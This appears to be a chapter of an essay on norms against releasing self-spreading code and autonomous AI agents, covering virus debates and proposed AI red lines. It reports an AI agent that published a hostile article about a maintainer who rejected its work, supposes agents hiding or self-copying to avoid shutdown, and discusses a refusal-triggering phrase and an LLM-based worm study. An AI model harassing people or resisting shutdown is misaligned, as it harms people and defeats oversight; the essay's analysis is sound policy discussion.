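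*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) warns that a powerful AI outside human control "might be impossible to deter or threaten", because its motives would differ from ours. It also notes that deterrence fails when nobody can tell who carried out an attack. This applies to operators as well, since an agent that pays its own bills may leave no trail back to the person who started it.

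Today's agents are much weaker than the systems they have in mind, but threatening one still makes little sense. A fine has no effect on a program unless it needs the money to run. If its instructions are to keep running, a threat to shut it down might lead it to hide or make more copies of itself. Simple software doesn't detect threats at all. Months after the booter raids, Vu and colleagues found programs, probably run by resellers, still sending attack orders to sites that the police had seized.

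An agent built on a language model would read a warning banner like Maimon's, and it might leave because its developer had trained it not to break into computers, rather than out of fear. But an operator could choose a model without that training. Rerunning the experiment with agents as the intruders could show how often they leave. Until then, the safer way to deal with the agent itself is to deny it a server or a model, because it can't run without both, whatever its instructions are.

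## What past disputes show about norms against release

Most people who could release a worm or an agent never will, and fear of prison is probably not the main reason. Some think it would be wrong, or know that people they respect would think less of them. A norm is a rule that people maintain by approving of those who follow it and disapproving of those who break it. Norms take few resources to enforce, but they have little influence on someone who is anonymous or doesn't care what others think.

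There can be separate norms against writing self-spreading code, publishing it and releasing it. People argued about all three norms in the case of computer viruses, and those who rejected one often accepted another.

### Could a virus be useful?

Fred Cohen, the computer scientist who first formally defined viruses in 1984, thought some could be useful. Computers are idle most of the time, and IT World Canada's *Viruses* describes his idea that self-copying programs could find this unused capacity and work together on very large problems. He also experimented with programs that deleted unwanted files across a network. According to *Viruses Are Good for You*, the copies varied their methods at random, and the least wasteful ones survived. Cohen offered $1,000 for the first clearly useful virus, but *Are There Good Viruses?* says he hadn't paid it.

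Vesselin Bontchev replied in a 1994 conference paper, *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* He had asked members of an online forum what was wrong with the idea of good viruses, and the paper sorts their answers into twelve objections. The main ones concern consent, control and side effects.

The objection about consent applies even to a virus that works perfectly, because people have a right to decide what runs on their computers. Asking permission first doesn't fully solve this. Bontchev imagined a virus interrupting an urgent program on a hospital computer to ask for permission, with nobody there to answer. Cohen's file-deleting program looked for a file that the administrator had left as an invitation, which was better, but nothing proved that a copy of the program was genuine. Bontchev proposed that the user send a signed request for a particular program. The program would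 then prove its identity with its own signature, and would do nothing without a request.

This meets the objection, but the result is hardly a virus any more. Schneier (2008), in *Benevolent Worms*, argued that a worm spreads less well if it gives users a choice and an easy way to uninstall it, but that a small, quiet worm that is hard to stop is a bad way to distribute software.

The objection about control is that an author can't predict which machines a virus will reach, or reliably fix a bug in copies that have already spread. Bontchev's example was a worm that two Xerox researchers built to share work among idle computers. Corrupted copies sometimes crashed machines across the network overnight, and the researchers stopped the experiment. Better engineering can reduce this problem. Bontchev wanted every copy to obey signed orders to update or terminate itself. The ecologist Tom Ray planned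 to let self-copying programs evolve only inside a simulated computer on volunteers' machines, so that any that escaped couldn't run.

The Cruncher virus compressed programs to save disk space, but some programs stopped working when compressed. Bontchev would have accepted side effects that were negligible next to the benefit, so his objection to side effects doesn't rule out every virus.

Another of the twelve objections, that an ordinary program could do the same job, weakened Cohen's case more. One virus encrypted the user's disk to keep it private, but Bontchev found that the virus was practical only with its automatic spreading turned off. The best counterexample he could find was antivirus software that copied its own updates to each computer joining a company's network. Cohen's definition of a virus is broad enough to include this software, and can even cover a program for copying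 disks, but few other people would call the antivirus software a virus.

### Do the objections apply to a useful agent?

An AI agent released to fix bugs in free software, which was MJ Rathbun's job, runs on a machine that its operator provides. It needs nobody else's consent to run there, but it does need consent for what it does to other people. A project that invites bug fixes has agreed to receive them, on its own terms. Scott Shambaugh never agreed to let MJ Rathbun research his background and publish an article attacking him.

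The objection about control applies fully to an agent that no one can call back, and partly to one that is only unsupervised. The main side effect is that volunteers spend time reading what the agent sends them, even when its fixes are good.

The hardest objection to answer may be that releasing the agent achieves little that supervising it wouldn't. The operator could run the same agent, check each fix before sending it, and give the project everything useful. Leaving the agent unsupervised saves the operator's time mostly by passing the checking on to strangers. An exception could be an agent meant to keep publishing banned news after the police arrest its operator. The lack of an off switch would be useful there, though it would be just as useful to someone spreading lies.

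It also matters who benefits. ESET distinguishes a virus meant to do something widely seen as beneficial, such as patching a computer, from "righteous malware", which serves the people who deploy it at the target's expense. The company had governments and police in mind, but the distinction also matters for an agent that has to earn its own running costs, because its operator may call it useful when it mainly benefits the operator.

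### Who accepted the norm against beneficial viruses

Security companies and most researchers sided with Bontchev. WeLiveSecurity's *The Good Virus* (2011) says that the industry now works roughly according to his model of automatic antivirus updates. According to Schneier, Microsoft tried to dispel a rumour in 2008 that it was developing benevolent worms. The company evidently thought that being seen to release even helpful worms would hurt its reputation.

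Anonymous programmers were harder to persuade. Welchia, which spread by itself to repair Windows machines, appeared nine years after Bontchev's paper, and Wifatch came later. In *Good Worms Are a Bad Idea*, Seltzer (2008) called good worms one of those ideas that seem to live forever. Schneier noted that part of the appeal is that ethical programmers can share in the fun of designing worms.

The disapproval may also have gone too far. In *Interview with Fred Cohen*, Cohen said that many colleagues had blackballed him for refusing to renounce benevolent viruses. This is only his account, but his experiments belonged on networks whose administrators had agreed to them. A norm against release doesn't require punishing people for discussing the idea.

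### Publishing virus code

Virus writers defended publication as freedom of information, and some respectable people also supported it. Mark Ludwig, who had a doctorate in physics, wanted to study viruses as a form of artificial life. Antivirus researchers shared samples only within a trusted circle and turned him away, so he set up a bulletin board and paid $25 for each virus uploaded. In 1991 he published *The Little Black Book of Computer Viruses*, which included the code for four viruses that did no deliberate damage and instructions for keeping them contained. Some corporate users also told Gordon that published code kept their security staff up to date.

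According to an insider's account in CircleID, the antivirus companies wanted an "iron grip" on samples so that only they could sell products. But even if their motive was selfish, publishing the samples could still be dangerous.

David Chess, a researcher at IBM, made the best argument against publishing viruses. Publishing a security flaw can be a justified last resort when a company has ignored private warnings, because it pressures the company to fix the flaw. Once users install the fix, the published information does little harm. But as Chess told Gordon, viruses "don't go away when you just fix a bug". Many viruses of the time didn't use a flaw. They spread because one program could modify another, so publishing them helped people who wanted to copy them but gave no company a flaw to fix.

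His argument is weaker for a worm that depends on a single flaw. *Wired Magazine Story to Detail Slammer Web Attack* (Stevenson, 2003) reported that *Wired* planned to print the Slammer worm's code. Techdirt's *Wired To Publish Details Of Slammer Code* quotes an editor there who argued that people able to cause havoc didn't need the magazine, while people able to prevent it did read *Wired*. Microsoft had released a patch six months before Slammer appeared, and Techdirt's *How Slammer Slammed* points out that the code had been online for months. Printing it probably added little risk, but it's hard to see what readers gained from it that a description wouldn't have given them.

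Publication did lead to more viruses in the wild. Bontchev wrote that variants of many of Ludwig's viruses were spreading and causing damage. Copies of Mirai and Shai-Hulud also appeared soon after their creators published the code. So the antivirus researchers were right about the risk, but few people outside their industry accepted the norm. Several computer magazines dropped Ludwig's advertisements, but his book sold steadily for years. A French court blocked publication of the translation with its code, but the case collapsed after five months.

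Internet providers had more success in a narrower area, the distribution of viruses by their own customers. Gordon reported in 1999 that many providers had banned it because they feared lawsuits. A provider could close a customer's account without persuading the customer that publishing viruses was wrong, although the customer could look for another provider.

Some people rejected the norm against publishing virus code but accepted the norm against releasing viruses. By 1995 the virus magazine 40Hex disapproved of anyone who released a virus, though it still printed working code. Its founder, Hellraiser, had infected as many computers as he could with his first virus. He later gave up destructive payloads because they gave virus writing a bad name, and then stopped altogether because he decided it was wrong to "pollute" other people's systems. He was also getting bored with the programming,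 which may have contributed to his decision.

### The Calgary course

In May 2003 the University of Calgary announced a course in which students would write viruses and other malware. John Aycock, who taught it, thought that people who stop viruses should also be able to write them. Virus Bulletin's *School without thought* (2003) called this "barking up the very wrong tree".

Two associations of antivirus professionals organised a protest against the University of Calgary's virus-writing course, and more than 160 people in the industry signed a public letter. The statement in Help Net Security's *AVIEN Reaction on Computer Viruses University Course* argued that doctors don't create new diseases to understand old ones, and that students could dissect existing viruses instead. It warned that a student's virus might escape, and that the university would seem to endorse the excuse that virus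 writing is research. Some companies said they wouldn't hire the students, according to *Univ. of Calgary Defends Decision to Offer Virus-Writing Course* (2003).

One reader, Scott Cruzen, replied to Virus Bulletin that writing viruses might not be necessary but was probably the easiest way to learn how to stop them. He also doubted that companies that depend on subscription income would look for lasting solutions.

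The university went ahead. Aycock and Barker (2004), in *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory*, described safeguards that went well beyond a locked room:

- Students signed a legal agreement, and about a fifth of the course covered law and ethics before they could enter the laboratory.
- They worked in pairs, and a computer could be used only when both partners had logged in. Breaking the rules therefore took two people.
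- The laboratory had no outside network connection. Cameras watched the door and the server, and nobody could take phones or storage media past a line on the floor. Aycock left his own phone behind where the students could see him do it.
- Staff wiped the hard drives at the end.

The course went ahead despite the protest, but criticism made it safer. Aycock and Barker had planned to let students bring storage media into the laboratory as long as the media never left, but dropped the idea after reviewers objected. Antivirus researchers were among those who checked the laboratory's rules.

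Ford and Allen (2008), in *Malware teaching considered harmful?*, found no immediate damage from the Calgary course five years later. This is mildly reassuring, though an escaped virus might not have been traceable to a student. They taught their own malware course in Florida without virus writing and thought it worked well. They conceded that writing a virus might hold students' attention better, but judged that this didn't justify the risk. They also pointed out that the protests had publicized the Calgary approach, while almost nobody had heard of their own course.

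The norm against writing viruses was held mainly by the antivirus industry. When Calgary added a course on writing spam and spyware, EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course* reported a warmer response, and the head of one filtering company said he would prefer to hire people with that training. Academic malware research was growing by 2014, according to Sullins's *A Case Study in Malware Research Ethics Education* (2014). But courses may have stayed rare, since George Ledin, who taught one in California, was still complaining in *Communications of the ACM* in 2011 about the lack of them.

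### What the norms changed

The norm against release had by far the widest support. Bontchev, later issues of 40Hex and the Calgary teachers disagreed about nearly everything else, but none of them defended putting a virus on a stranger's computer. The norm influenced companies and universities because they had reputations to protect. It also changed how some virus writers behaved, while others published their code and left the release to someone else.

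Gordon cited research that found young people respond more to friends, family and others they respect than to fear of the law. That fits Hellraiser and helps explain why the antivirus industry had so little influence on virus writers, many of whom despised it. Programmers who build AI agents might be better placed to discourage release. But when Vitalik Buterin, one of the most respected people in cryptocurrency, objected to Automaton, its creator defended the project.

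### Norms for AI agents

Several norms for AI agents are now taking shape. They differ in who could enforce them and whom they would reach.

| Proposed norm | Who could enforce it | Whom it would reach | Whom it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI copies itself without human approval | Governments, through AI developers | Companies testing or selling models | Operators who order the copying |
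| No AI that people can't shut down | Governments, developers and hosting companies | People who build agents openly for status, profit or a cause | People using open-weight models on hidden or scattered machines |
| Agents identify themselves and a responsible person | Websites, hosts and payment companies | Hobbyists and legitimate businesses | Criminals with false or stolen accounts |
| A person checks an agent's contributions | The people who run each project | Curious operators and those seeking credit | Agents that pass as human |
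| Researchers withhold dangerous details | Researchers, universities and publishers | People who would need instructions | Skilled groups that can do the work themselves |

Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, proposed the first of these at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. Their statement said that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This is a sensible rule for preventing escapes, but it doesn't rule out deliberate release, because the person releasing the agent has approved the copying. To do that, it would need to require approval from someone who answers to the public, or at least from the owners of the machines involved.

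The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, comes closer. Its suggested limits include bans on AI systems that copy themselves without human authorisation and on systems that people couldn't immediately shut down after losing control of them. An agent designed so that nobody could shut it down would clearly break the second ban. The signatories asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026, a deadline they seem likely to miss. Until governments act, the call is a statement of opinion, much like the letter against the Calgary course, although its signatories come from many more fields.

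### Naming the agent and its operator

After the AI agent MJ Rathbun attacked him, Shambaugh argued in The Shamblog for rules to identify AI agents, trace them to their owners and hold operators liable, and said platforms should have a duty to enforce them. He compared his case with a mistake by the news site Ars Technica, where a reporter had used AI and published invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh. The reporter apologised and the site retracted the article. Readers knew whom to blame, and both the reporter and the site had reputations to lose. The agent's operator was anonymous, so readers could not tell who was responsible and the operator's reputation was not at risk.

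Labeling an account as an AI is much easier than identifying who runs it. MJ Rathbun did little to hide that it was an agent, but that didn't help Shambaugh find its operator. GitHub, where it submitted code, already requires a human to set up any automated account and take responsibility for it, but doesn't make that person's name public. A platform could verify the name and disclose it only after serious harm, which would protect people with good reasons for anonymity. This would identify careless hobbyists who use their own details, but not criminals who buy someone else's.

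Informal pressure may have worked in this case. Shambaugh asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether MJ Rathbun was theirs, and offered to let the owner reply anonymously. The operator soon came forward. It is impossible to tell whether the appeal or the publicity prompted this. An operator who wanted money or damage would probably have ignored both.

Projects can also refuse work that no person has checked. Matplotlib, which Shambaugh helps maintain, requires that a human understand each change. Its maintainers can enforce this rule by closing a submission, but the agent can then go elsewhere, as MJ Rathbun did. Enforcing the rule also exposed Shambaugh to the attack. Volunteers will be less willing to turn agents away if they expect a hostile article about them each time.

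Other people tried to enforce norms themselves. A reader of The Shamblog reported that many people had posted on the agent's pages a phrase that makes Anthropic's Claude models refuse to continue. This could hamper an agent running on Claude, but the operator used models from several companies. The phrase may also have stopped Claude from helping Shambaugh investigate.

### What AI worm researchers publish

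In 2026, Guan and colleagues in Toronto, who had built a worm around a language model, had to decide how much to publish, a question their predecessors had argued about. They withheld the code, the name of the model, and the details of how the worm planned its attacks and used its tools. They gave the worm no means of hiding, and asked Canadian authorities how to publish without helping attackers. They are working with their university on a way for vetted researchers to request the code.

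Guan and colleagues argued that staying silent would have been unethical, because criminals and governments were probably doing similar work and defenders needed time to prepare. Chess's argument applies fully to their code, since fixing one flaw wouldn't stop a worm that can find another. It applies less to their warning, because companies can respond by dividing their networks into separate parts and installing patches faster.

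Under their compromise, other scientists can't fully check the results because they don't know which model the worm used, and a skilled attacker has still learned that the approach works. However, the compromise probably keeps the worm away from people who could run a finished program but couldn't build one, including many of those who might release it out of curiosity. This protection will last only as long as such a worm is difficult to build, and only if everyone else who builds one is equally careful.
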